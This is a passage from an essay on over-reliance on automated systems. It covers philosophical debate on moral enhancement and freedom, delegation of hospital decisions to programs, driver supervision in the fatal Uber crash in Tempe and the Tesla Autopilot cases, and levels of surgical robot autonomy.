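Harris located freedom in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. A drug that made people want to do good so strongly that they could do nothing else would close that gap, but teaching them something would not. DeGrazia therefore thinks Harris's objection applies only to motivation, and finds it quite implausible that better insight could threaten anyone's freedom.

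DeGrazia's reply depends on what freedom is. Some philosophers hold that nothing causes a free choice except the person who makes it. If they are right, DeGrazia argues, a drug is just another cause and cannot affect her freedom. This argument seems hasty, since a drug might still narrow the range of actions she seriously considers, even if nothing determines which one she chooses. Others hold that a person acts freely when she does what she wants without being forced, even though her wants have causes. DeGrazia's reply works better on this view. A drug that strengthens her wish to help a stranger does not make her help unfree, just as the caffeine in DeGrazia's tea does not take away his credit for writing his paper.

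A critic may insist that a person helps freely only if she could have refused. DeGrazia answers that he is psychologically incapable of stabbing someone he believes to be innocent and harmless. This is because of his values rather than squeamishness, since he could probably stab a person who was trying to kill someone he loves if there were no gentler way to stop it. He refrains from stabbing the innocent freely, although he could not do otherwise. A good upbringing makes some acts unthinkable in the same way, and nobody objects that it destroys freedom.

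Harry Frankfurt's thought experiment supports the same conclusion. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, unaware that someone else would have made him do it if he had hesitated. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he is still responsible because the other person played no part in what he did.

### When an action is one's own

DeGrazia's 2014 paper gives three conditions for acting autonomously, which he treats as acting freely:

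1. The person does something intentionally because she prefers to do it.
2. She has this preference because she identifies with it and prefers to have it, or would if she thought about it.
3. She does not identify with it mainly because of influences that she would find alienating on careful reflection.

Someone who takes a drug to become more generous, and later gives money to a stranger, can meet all of these conditions. She wants to give, is glad that she wants to, and, because she chose the drug, doesn't resent it.

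DeGrazia concedes that some interventions would take freedom away. He imagines a chip in a man's brain that makes the man change his mind whenever he decides to commit a certain kind of wrong. DeGrazia finds it plausible that the man would be unfree with respect to those acts, even if he had welcomed the chip.

The three conditions don't easily support this verdict. Once the chip has changed his mind, the man may prefer to do right and identify with that preference, and if he asked for the chip, he presumably doesn't find it alienating. He would then count as autonomous. But he has no part in changing his mind, since the chip reverses his decision without giving him a reason. A friend who talked him out of it would have reversed the same decision through the man's own judgement.

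DeGrazia's later account, in *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), handles the chip better. On this account, an agent acts autonomously if and only if she acts intentionally, with sufficient understanding, sufficiently free of controlling influences, and in light of her own values. DeGrazia asks whether robots could one day meet these conditions, not whether people who rely on machines still do. But the conditions apply to people too, and the chip is surely a controlling influence whether or not the man likes it. The account also explicitly requires understanding, the condition that people who follow a machine's advice are most likely to fail.

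### How much freedom is worth

DeGrazia thinks moral bioenhancement could be worth having even if it reduced freedom. He imagines that we could measure freedom, and that enhancement cut it by 25 per cent across the board but also ended war and starvation and gave everyone the basic necessities of life. He would accept the loss if it were necessary for such a gain. He also imagines a chip whose only effect is to remove all of a man's freedom to commit rape or molest children. He considers this no great loss, and points out that the man might even end up with more freedom by staying out of prison.

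DeGrazia concludes that freedom gives moral behaviour a special value but does not override everything else. He holds that people's actions, and the results they can expect from them, are also extremely important, however freely they act. He admits that he asserts this rather than arguing for it, because he is confident that most readers will agree.

Most readers will probably accept the trade, since a starving child gains as much from a meal whether or not the giver could have kept it. But someone who would rather die than lose his freedom will refuse, and DeGrazia has no argument that would change his mind. The two philosophers also partly value different things. Harris is concerned with what makes a person virtuous, and DeGrazia mainly with how people's conduct affects others. The two benefits officers' decisions were equally good for the woman with the shared account, though only one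 officer showed any judgement.

The 25 per cent case refutes the view that no gain could justify losing some freedom. It doesn't show how small a gain would still be enough, and cutting fraud by 2 per cent is a much smaller gain than ending war. Everyone in DeGrazia's example also gives up freedom and lives in the better world that results, whereas a fraud program may restrict officers and claimants mostly for the benefit of taxpayers.

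### Replies from Harris, Agar and Danaher

Harris objected to how DeGrazia had presented him. In *Taking liberties with free fall* (2014), he denies that moral bioenhancement is inherently wrong and points out that he has advocated human enhancement for over 30 years. Their dispute is therefore about which methods leave people free. Harris also defines enhancement by its effects, whereas DeGrazia defines it by what an intervention aims at. Harris's definition is safer to apply to machines, because a program designed to improve officers' judgement would count as an enhancement under DeGrazia's definition even if it made their judgement worse.

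Nicholas Agar (2013), in *A question about defining moral bioenhancement*, calls DeGrazia's reply to the worry about freedom "decisive". But he thinks we also need to distinguish improvements up to normal human levels from improvements beyond them, as we do when a hormone treats anaemia in a patient but counts as doping in a healthy cyclist. A related argument he made against the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu shows why he is cautious about moral bioenhancement. As *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?* summarises it, normal moral judgement involves a balance of several capacities, and boosting only some of them upsets the balance and leads to mistakes. The paper replies that strength in one moral capacity need not make judgement worse.

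Agar's argument applies well to machines. A program that alerts officers to signs of fraud but never to signs of hardship could make them harsher, even if every alert were accurate. The reply also applies, but only for officers with enough time to look for hardship themselves.

Danaher, who defends responsibility gaps in tragic choices, has also suggested that moral freedom makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse but isn't good in itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good deed adds 10 points if someone does it freely and 8 if she doesn't, and that a bad deed subtracts 10 if she does it freely and 8 if she doesn't. A person who freely does nine good deeds and one bad one scores 80. If a machine made all ten deeds good by taking away her freedom, she would also score 80. The machine would be an improvement only for people who do wrong more than one time in ten. Nobody can measure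 deeds this way, but the example shows how Harris could be right about conscientious people and DeGrazia about people who do wrong more often.

### Three programs for a hospital committee

DeGrazia's four conditions give different results for different kinds of machine. Suppose a hospital committee must decide which of several patients gets a scarce bed. It could use a program that lists relevant considerations, one that ranks the patients without explaining why, or one that itself assigns the bed or blocks certain choices.

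| What the program does | Do members act intentionally? | Do they understand enough? | Are they free of control? | Do they act on their own values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists considerations | Yes | Often more than without it | Yes, unless the list is badly slanted | Yes |
| Gives a ranking that they approve without understanding it | Yes, in approving it | No | Usually, though managers may press them to agree | Only if they have endorsed the program's values |
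| Assigns the bed | No, once it is running | They may not even know of the decision | They have no action left to control | Only if they helped to set its rules |
| Blocks certain choices | Yes, among the choices that remain | Only if they know what it blocks and why | Not for the choices it blocks | Only if they accept the rule behind the block |

The program that lists considerations might include the fact that a homeless patient has nowhere to recover if the hospital sends him away. A member who hadn't thought of this gains insight in DeGrazia's sense, and she can still decide that another patient needs the bed more. But a list can also steer people, as Zeiser warned, for instance by leaving out who has waited longest. The experiments on moral advice suggest that members might not notice.

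The ranking raises a problem that drugs rarely do. DeGrazia could treat insight as the harmless kind of improvement because the person who gains it understands more than she did before. A machine, however, may do the reasoning without improving its user's understanding. Erler and Müller, in *AI as IA*, write that a calculator relieves us of mathematical reasoning by doing it for us. They also consider a challenge from the extended mind thesis, the view that a tool such as a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. Even if that thesis is true, a bare ranking gives the committee an answer but no understanding of why it is right, so it is a poor candidate for moral insight.

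A defender might reply that people can understand enough to defer. A patient who follows her surgeon's advice knows little about surgery, but she can still consent autonomously because she knows the risks and what she hopes to gain. Likewise, a committee member who decides to follow the program because she knows how well it has done in the past would be deferring autonomously. DeGrazia similarly says that choosing to drink tea expresses his own agency.

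But the tea doesn't decide what he writes. If the member can't say why the program ranked one patient above another, she has autonomously chosen a method but not the patient. That may be enough when a person takes advice about her own life. It is less satisfactory when she decides for other people, who may ask for her reasons and, if Susienka's dignity argument is right, also have a claim to her attention.

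If a program assigns the bed without the committee, the committee's members make no decision, autonomous or not. Any autonomy that remains belongs to the people who set the program up and can change it. Savulescu and Persson imagine an extreme case, a computer called the God Machine, which leaves people free except when they are about to cause great harm or injustice.

Blocking a choice is less intrusive than DeGrazia's chip, which changes the person's mind. If a program stops a committee member from moving her cousin up the list, she is as corrupt as before and still free to choose wrongly, but she cannot carry out her choice. Someone who values the freedom to fall because virtue lies in choosing well should find this easier to accept than the chip. DeGrazia would presumably accept it too, if the program blocked only acts as plainly wrong as those in his example.

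A block can still give the wrong result in exceptional cases. DeGrazia's inability to stab people depends on the facts, since it would disappear if the person were a murderer about to strike. A rule that no member may ever move a relative up the list is cruder because it has no exceptions. If a member's cousin really is the sickest patient and nobody else has noticed, the program will keep her from getting a bed she should have.

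### Better behaviour with less insight

DeGrazia's view supports delegation where it would bring large and proven gains. He thinks we mainly want moral behaviour to make the world better, and he doesn't require every good act to come from good judgement. If a program would reliably save many more patients than the committee does, the members would need a better reason to reject it than wanting to decide for themselves.

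His view also gives a reason to worry when people's insight declines, because insight helps produce good behaviour. How much this matters depends on how often they will need it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the committee gets 80 decisions in 100 right and the program gets 90 right. After years of approving the program's rankings, the members would get only 65 right by themselves. If the program is unavailable for one decision in ten, the hospital still averages 87.5 right in 100, more than the committee's original 80. The hospital would do worse than before only if the members had to decide alone more than 40 per cent of the time.

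So even a severe loss of insight is not enough to condemn delegation. The loss does more damage when the program fails without anyone noticing. Suppose the hospital starts admitting a new kind of patient, and the program gets only 70 in 100 of these decisions right. The old committee might have got 80 right and could have seen that something was wrong. The new members would get 65 right, so they would do worse than the program if they took over, and they may not realise that someone more skilled should.

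If moral insight is also valuable in itself, its loss is regrettable even when the program never fails. DeGrazia allows for this possibility, but the hospital would have to weigh that loss against the right decisions it now makes about ten more patients in every hundred.

### Where the idealising assumptions fail

DeGrazia sets the practical objections aside to ask whether moral bioenhancement is wrong in itself. He supposes that it is safe and effective, that the state provides it to anyone who can't afford it, that traditional ways of improving people have proved disappointing, and that there is no realistic reason to fear long-term harm to society. For the real world, he recommends only that the state support research and let properly regulated companies do the same. Using his conclusion to justify automated systems that don't meet these assumptions would require further argument, although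 such systems don't disprove it.

We can reasonably assume that a program will be effective at many predictions, given the record of formulas, but not at judging what a person deserves. Some of the experiments with doctors showed that a program that is accurate by itself may do little for the people who use it. We don't know how machine advice affects moral judgement in the long term, so we can't assume that it is safe.

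The assumption that everybody has access is also doubtful. A rich hospital may be able to buy a good program and pay people to check it, while a poor one can afford only the program. As for long-term harm to society, insurers that have dismissed everyone who could decide claims by hand would struggle to go back to it.

Traditional means have not always disappointed, either. The benefits officer with 36 seconds for each flag might decide very well if she had 12 minutes, but her agency has never tried it. DeGrazia accepted the 25 per cent loss of freedom only if it was necessary, and it is not necessary when an agency could get the same improvement by hiring more officers.

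A further difficulty is that DeGrazia's argument is most persuasive when adults choose an enhancement for themselves, because they are then unlikely to find its influence alienating. He also defends parents who choose for their children, but concedes that alienation is more likely in that case. An officer whose employer installs a program can complain or resign, but she has less choice than a person who asks for a drug, and the claimants have none.

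### Whose values to build in

Nobody can design a moral improvement without some idea of what is morally better, and people disagree about that. DeGrazia proposes that public policy should stick to improvements that all reasonable moral views would accept. He counts socialism, libertarianism and moral conservatism as reasonable, but not neo-Nazism or apartheid, and admits that defining "reasonable" without begging the question is very difficult. He thinks reasonable views agree on a fairly broad range of matters, including that sadism, weak will, prejudice against outsiders and the inability to grasp morally relevant details are bad.

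By this standard, a benefits agency could use a program that warns an officer when she rejects claimants with foreign names more often than others with similar files, because no reasonable view defends doing that. But the agency also has to decide how many honest people may wrongly lose their payments for each cheat it catches. Reasonable people agree that cutting off honest claimants and missing cheats both matter, and disagree about how many wrongful cut-offs are acceptable. DeGrazia notices the same difficulty with fairness, which progressives and conservatives both value although they disagree about what it requires in economic matters.

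The fraud program still needs a number to run. Agreement among reasonable views can therefore keep some values out of a public system, but it often can't settle how to weigh the rest. The agency could put the number to public debate, or it could have the program list considerations for officers to weigh, though officers would weigh them differently.

DeGrazia gives competent adults more latitude when they choose for themselves, and gives parents more latitude than the state when they choose for their children. A progressive may want more compassion for the needy, while a conservative may want a stronger sense of individual responsibility. By the same reasoning, people could choose a chatbot whose moral advice fits their own outlook. But if a company gives millions of users the same default values, its decision affects as many people as a public policy would, without any of them having voted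 for it. The case for latitude rests on people choosing their own values, so it applies to a chatbot only if users can find out which values shape its advice and change them.

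## Driving: supervising a car that drives itself

An automated system is harder to supervise in a car than in an office. A driver may have two seconds to respond when the car makes a mistake, while a benefits officer who is unsure about a flag can put the file aside until the afternoon, if her managers allow it. Driving is also unusually well documented, because the cars record what their sensors detected and what the driver did.

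### Who must watch the road?

Engineers describe automated cars using six levels set by SAE International, a technical standards body. For over-reliance, the main difference between the levels is who must watch the road.

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Who acts when the system reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | The driver | The driver |
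| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver | The driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | The driver, all the time | The driver, often without warning |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives in certain conditions | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 (high automation) | Drives in certain areas or conditions | The system | The system, by bringing the car to safety |
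| 5 (full automation) | Drives wherever a person could | The system | The system |

At Level 2 the driver has little to do except wait for a failure, a job Bainbridge thought people could not do. The failure may also come without warning, because software that doesn't recognise a lorry can't warn the driver that it has missed one.

At Level 3 the driver may look away until the system alerts her to take over. This requires less of her attention, but she may be halfway through an email when the alert comes. At Level 4 nobody has to take over at short notice. A person may still have to drive where the system can't, but while it is driving she is a passenger and can sleep.

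The levels describe how a person and a system are supposed to divide the work of driving. They don't measure how well either does it, so a bad Level 4 system could easily be more dangerous than a good Level 2 system with an attentive driver.

### Taking over at 30 metres a second

To take over, a driver has to notice an alert, look up, understand the situation and then steer or brake. At 67 miles an hour, the car travels about 30 metres for every second this takes.

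*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. It gives some idea of how long the operator of an automated car can take to respond. Earlier in the same trip, the operator took control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was switching off. Just before the crash, she started to steer about a second after looking up. At motorway speed, a car would travel 90 metres in the first interval and about 30 metres in the second.

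She would also need room to stop. Police found that the car could slow by about 9 metres per second each second on that road, so it would need about 50 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. A driver who takes 3 seconds to respond and then brakes as hard as possible stops about 140 metres from where she heard the alert. If she needs 10 seconds to put down her email and make sense of the traffic, she stops after about 350 metres. A Level 3 system would have to detect the trouble from that far away or start slowing down by itself.

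One operator's times don't show how long drivers usually need. She was trained, and the earlier alert told her exactly what to do. A driver who gets a vaguer warning, or none, has to work out what is wrong before choosing between braking and steering.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

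| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
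| about 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes control | Starts to steer |

The system detected Herzberg early but could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It then treated her as stationary or, after briefly tracking her as a vehicle or bicycle, as travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross the road outside a crossing.

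Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, not just make it less severe, so the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of her path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could work together.

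According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond. Vasquez had looked down at the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

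The NTSB calls this distraction both deliberate and "a typical effect of automation complacency". The two descriptions are compatible. Vasquez chose to look away, but few people would watch a programme for half an hour while steering a car themselves. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and most of what she had seen would have suggested that looking away was safe.

Uber had cameras inside the cars that could have shown what its operators were doing, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator used to record unusual events and could have reminded the first to watch the road.

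The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign blame. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

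The criminal law divided responsibility less evenly. A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She could have prevented the death by doing her job, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone. But Uber had made that job harder and hardly checked whether she was doing it.

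*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, classifies Uber's car as Level 3 and questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. Uber was aiming for a car that needed no driver on its mapped routes. Until then, Vasquez had to watch the road all the time, like a driver at Level 2. The level engineers hope to reach is a poor guide to what the person in the seat must do during testing.

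### Tesla's Autopilot

Vasquez was a paid operator with three weeks of training, but Tesla sold a Level 2 system called Autopilot to ordinary drivers, who needed no such training. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after several crashes. NHTSA later widened the investigation to cover how drivers supervised the system, according to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*.

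NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially said to have been in use. NHTSA set aside many of them, for instance because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

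For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those 59. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres in 5 seconds, which is far enough for a driver to respond as slowly as Vasquez did to the earlier alert and still stop. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

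This is strong evidence that many of these drivers were not watching. It doesn't show how often drivers using Autopilot fail to watch, because the crash files, like other incident records, leave out the mistakes that people caught in time. It also doesn't show whether these drivers crash more often than they would without Autopilot, since people who steer for themselves also hit things they could have seen.

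Crash rates could settle the second question, but the data were poor. Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags go off in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record. Tesla could miss even a severe crash if the car had no mobile signal or its antenna broke. A comparison would also have to allow for where people use Autopilot, since a mile of motorway usually has fewer hazards than a mile of city streets.

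NHTSA also faulted the design, calling Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with a system they could use very freely. If a driver corrected the steering, Autopilot stopped steering, whereas competing systems paused and then resumed. This could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. In 55 crashes, drivers seem to have accidentally switched off automatic steering while the car kept controlling its speed, so for a few seconds nobody was steering. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much.

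In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars equipped with Autopilot, more than 2 million in the United States according to the news site Quartz. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It issued a software update with stricter checks, which could eventually suspend a driver's use of automatic steering if she repeatedly failed to pay attention, as Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened* explains. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation but opened a review of the update, because updated cars had crashed and its own early tests had raised concerns.

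### The Benavides verdict

One crash that reached a jury happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Parameter's *Federal judge upholds $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive.

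According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla argued that it should not have to pay for a distracted driver's actions and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

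The Florida jury could hold both the driver and the company responsible, because a civil court can divide responsibility by percentages. The criminal case over Herzberg's death, by contrast, ended with one person convicted and the company uncharged. Sharing responsibility seems more accurate for supervised driving, because McGee should have been looking at the road and Tesla could foresee that some drivers wouldn't be.

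### Keeping the driver attentive

A car can check whether its driver is paying attention, for instance by sensing her hands on the wheel or tracking her eyes with a camera. The choice of check matters, because a driver can keep her hands on the wheel while reading a message in her lap. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting the engagement requirements Tesla had before the recall.

Watching the driver's eyes is more informative. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also went back to two operators in each car. The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the problem. Such a camera would presumably have caught Vasquez long before the crash, since she looked away for at least 3 seconds seven times in the last three minutes.

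But even a good camera has limits. If it waits four seconds before sounding an alert, a car at motorway speed travels 120 metres in that time. If it sounds the alert after one second, it will annoy drivers who are checking a mirror or reading a road sign, and they may learn to ignore it or try to switch it off. It also can't detect whether someone looking straight ahead is thinking about the road.

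The crashes of updated Teslas are weak evidence that stricter checks fail, because some cars in a fleet of 2 million will crash however strict the checks are. To find out whether the update helped, researchers would need to compare crashes per mile before and after it, on similar roads. They could also give some drivers the stricter checks before others and compare the two groups.

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) discusses an argument by the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who think it would be unfair to expect users of highly automated cars to prevent accidents. If accidents are rare enough, nobody can reasonably stay attentive enough to step in. They propose that all users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. This is persuasive for a car that needs help once in ten years, but less so for Autopilot as McGee used it, because he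 was searching the floor for a phone at 62 miles an hour, which any driver can avoid doing.

### Cars without a driver

Removing the driver avoids the problem of keeping a driver attentive. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, carries passengers in Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its researchers have reported in peer-reviewed studies that these taxis have markedly fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

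Whether driverless cars appear safer than human drivers depends on which crashes and which drivers are included. Companies have to report many minor collisions involving automated cars, but human drivers may not report similar ones. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are. Comparing only crashes that injure someone is fairer. The human drivers also include drunk people and people in old cars without automatic emergency braking. They should be included when estimating whether replacing today's traffic with driverless cars would save lives, but a sober person with a new car who is deciding whether to stop driving needs a comparison with drivers like her.

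Fatal crashes are too rare for a quick comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate, a self-driving fleet that was equally dangerous would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without one. A company's cars would therefore need to drive about that far without a fatal crash before their record alone was good evidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

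Good results for Waymo are also weak evidence about the safety of supervised cars. A Level 2 system can make far more mistakes than a driverless one and still be safe if its driver catches them, so its safety depends on how well the driver watches.

Driverless taxis still rely on remote staff, who usually don't steer the car but answer questions when it is stuck, such as whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. The car can wait for the answer, so a slow reply causes a traffic jam rather than a collision. If remote staff had to prevent collisions, they would have the same task as Vasquez, but with delayed video and perhaps several cars to watch.

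Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. Suppose 1,000 taxis each need help once every two hours, and each request takes a person a minute to answer. Nine people can just handle the 500 requests an hour. If a power cut then puts out the traffic lights and every taxi needs help within ten minutes, the last will wait nearly two hours. The company can hire more people, or improve the software so that the taxis can handle dark traffic lights without help.

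### Choosing the risks in advance

The designers of an automated car make much of the decision about whether to brake months in advance, for every shape the car will meet at the roadside, whereas a human driver decides on seeing each one.

Uber's one-second delay was a decision of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software reports 1,000 emergencies and only one is real. If the car brakes hard every time, other cars rear-end it 20 times, mostly with minor damage. If it waits a second to check, nearly all of those collisions disappear, but it may kill the one pedestrian who is really there. Drivers never face this choice because they meet emergencies one at a time. Uber presumably accepted the delay because it counted on the operator to brake in the meantime. It was therefore taking a moral risk with pedestrians' lives by assuming she would be paying attention.

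Philosophers have written more about dilemmas in which a car's software must determine who is killed. *‘That’s just weird’* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) reports interviews about these dilemmas with 46 experts, held between March 2022 and July 2023. Thirty-three had helped to develop automated cars, ten worked in related fields and three were regulators. The experts showed little agreement.

Sixteen experts said that the decisions come from outside the car. One said that "decisions are not made by AI, they're made by the designers of the AI". Others worried that a car has no empathy or gut feeling, though one of them thought a machine with a moral compass would be "just weird". Some preferred to let the machine decide because, they said, a driver with half a second to react isn't deciding anything. One of them thought writing the rules down would force people to say what their principles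 are.

Some experts also disliked the idea that every car would respond to a dilemma in the same way, whereas human drivers would vary. This variety does not seem to help the person in the road. If half of all drivers would swerve to avoid her and half would not, her survival depends on who happens to be driving. Variety does prevent one mistake from being repeated everywhere, but that is a reason to test the cars' rules carefully rather than to prefer rules that vary by chance.

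The interviews are useful for learning the range of experts' views, but not how common each view is. Most of the experts came from Europe and the United States, and the interviewers let them talk freely rather than asking everyone the same questions. Sixteen experts raised the designers' role, but the other 30 might have agreed if asked.

Milford and colleagues see a paradox in holding programmers responsible for decisions that nobody can trace. Nyholm's paper suggests how to resolve it. He points out that someone who chooses to use a dangerous device with random effects is responsible for the harm it does, even though she couldn't have predicted it. Similarly, designers who release a system they can't fully explain can be responsible for that choice, even if they can't say why the car made a particular turn.

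### Nyholm on shared agency

Nyholm argues that worries about responsibility gaps often rest on the mistaken idea that a self-driving car acts alone. He accepts that the car is an agent of a kind, because it pursues goals, such as reaching a shop, while responding to its surroundings and following traffic rules. But people set its goals and supervise it, and it can't discuss criticism or defend what it did. He therefore sees it as the junior partner in a collaboration that people lead.

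He compares the car to a child who robs a bank with an adult. Even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work, we hold the adult responsible, because the adult started the robbery and directs it. Likewise, doing most of the driving doesn't make the car responsible.

Responsibility depends on who supervises the car. When a Tesla driver died in 2016 after his car failed to detect a lorry, Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold the driver responsible if he really is supervising and would take over when needed. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus the same year, Google accepted some responsibility. Nyholm thinks this is fitting when the makers monitor the car and update its software to match how they think it should drive.

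In harder cases, he suggests deciding who is responsible by asking who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. He leaves open how to weigh the answers when they point to different people.

Nyholm's questions support dividing responsibility between the driver and the company in both the McGee and Tempe crashes. McGee could have stopped his car and was the only person in a position to see the junction, but Tesla had chosen how the system drove and how closely it checked on him. In Tempe, Vasquez could have braked, while Uber understood the system's limits and had the videos of its operators. Nyholm's treatment of the supervised car has a weakness, however, because he assumes that the driver would take over if necessary. NHTSA's crash files include many drivers who were supposed to take over and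 didn't.

His argument is better at rebutting the claim that nobody is responsible than at identifying who is. A company could accept that people lead the collaboration and still insist that the customer is always the one leading it. A court can test the company's claim by asking whether people can actually do the job it gave the customer.

With driverless cars, the customer chooses only where to go, and responsibility for how the car drives shifts towards the company. One interviewed expert, who worked for an operator, saw this as an advantage. If drivers speed past a school, the expert said, changing their habits could take 40 years, whereas a software update would slow every automated car the next day. An update that made the cars misjudge children near a school bus would spread just as fast. Parents at the school can complain to a neighbour who drives too quickly, but they would need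 a regulator to find out how much risk the company lets its cars take.

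## Surgery: robots, navigation aids and the surgeon's skill

Most robotic surgery is less automated than the name suggests. A surgeon who removes a prostate with the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, sits at a console a few feet from the patient and steers the instruments with her hands. The robot steadies her movements but doesn't decide where to cut. Surgeons used the da Vinci for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. A da Vinci should stop when its surgeon does, unlike the car in Tempe, which kept driving without Vasquez and so let her look away from the road.

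A navigation system can replace more of the surgeon's judgement than a surgical robot can, even though it doesn't hold the instruments. During a sinus operation, it shows her on a screen where the tip of her instrument is inside the patient's head. If the displayed position is off by a few millimetres, she may cut into the wrong tissue while believing that she made every decision herself.

A surgeon over-relies on a remote-controlled robot if she uses it for an operation she couldn't finish safely without it. She over-relies on a navigation system if she follows it when it is wrong, as some doctors follow faulty advice from a chatbot. A robot that performs part of an operation by itself can cause both problems.

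*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report by the International Electrotechnical Commission that separates four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. This division helps to show how much judgement a machine takes over. With the da Vinci, the surgeon performs all four functions. When a program proposes a route through the sinuses, it generates the option and the surgeon selects and executes it, but she relies partly on the same program to check whether she is still on course.

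### Levels of surgical autonomy

Engineers had a scale of automation for cars but none for medical robots, so in *Medical robotics* (2017) Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed one with six levels.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no autonomy) | Follows the surgeon's movements, perhaps on a smaller scale | Controls everything |
| 1 (robot assistance) | Guides or limits her movements | Keeps continuous control |
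| 2 (task autonomy) | Performs a task, such as a row of stitches where she has indicated | Starts the task, watches and intervenes if necessary |
| 3 (conditional autonomy) | Works out a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4 (high autonomy) | Makes medical decisions and operates, like a trainee | Supervises |
| 5 (full autonomy) | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Over-reliance becomes harder to avoid at Level 3. A surgeon can easily see whether a robot has put stitches where she wanted them, but to approve a plan she has to judge reasoning she didn't do herself.

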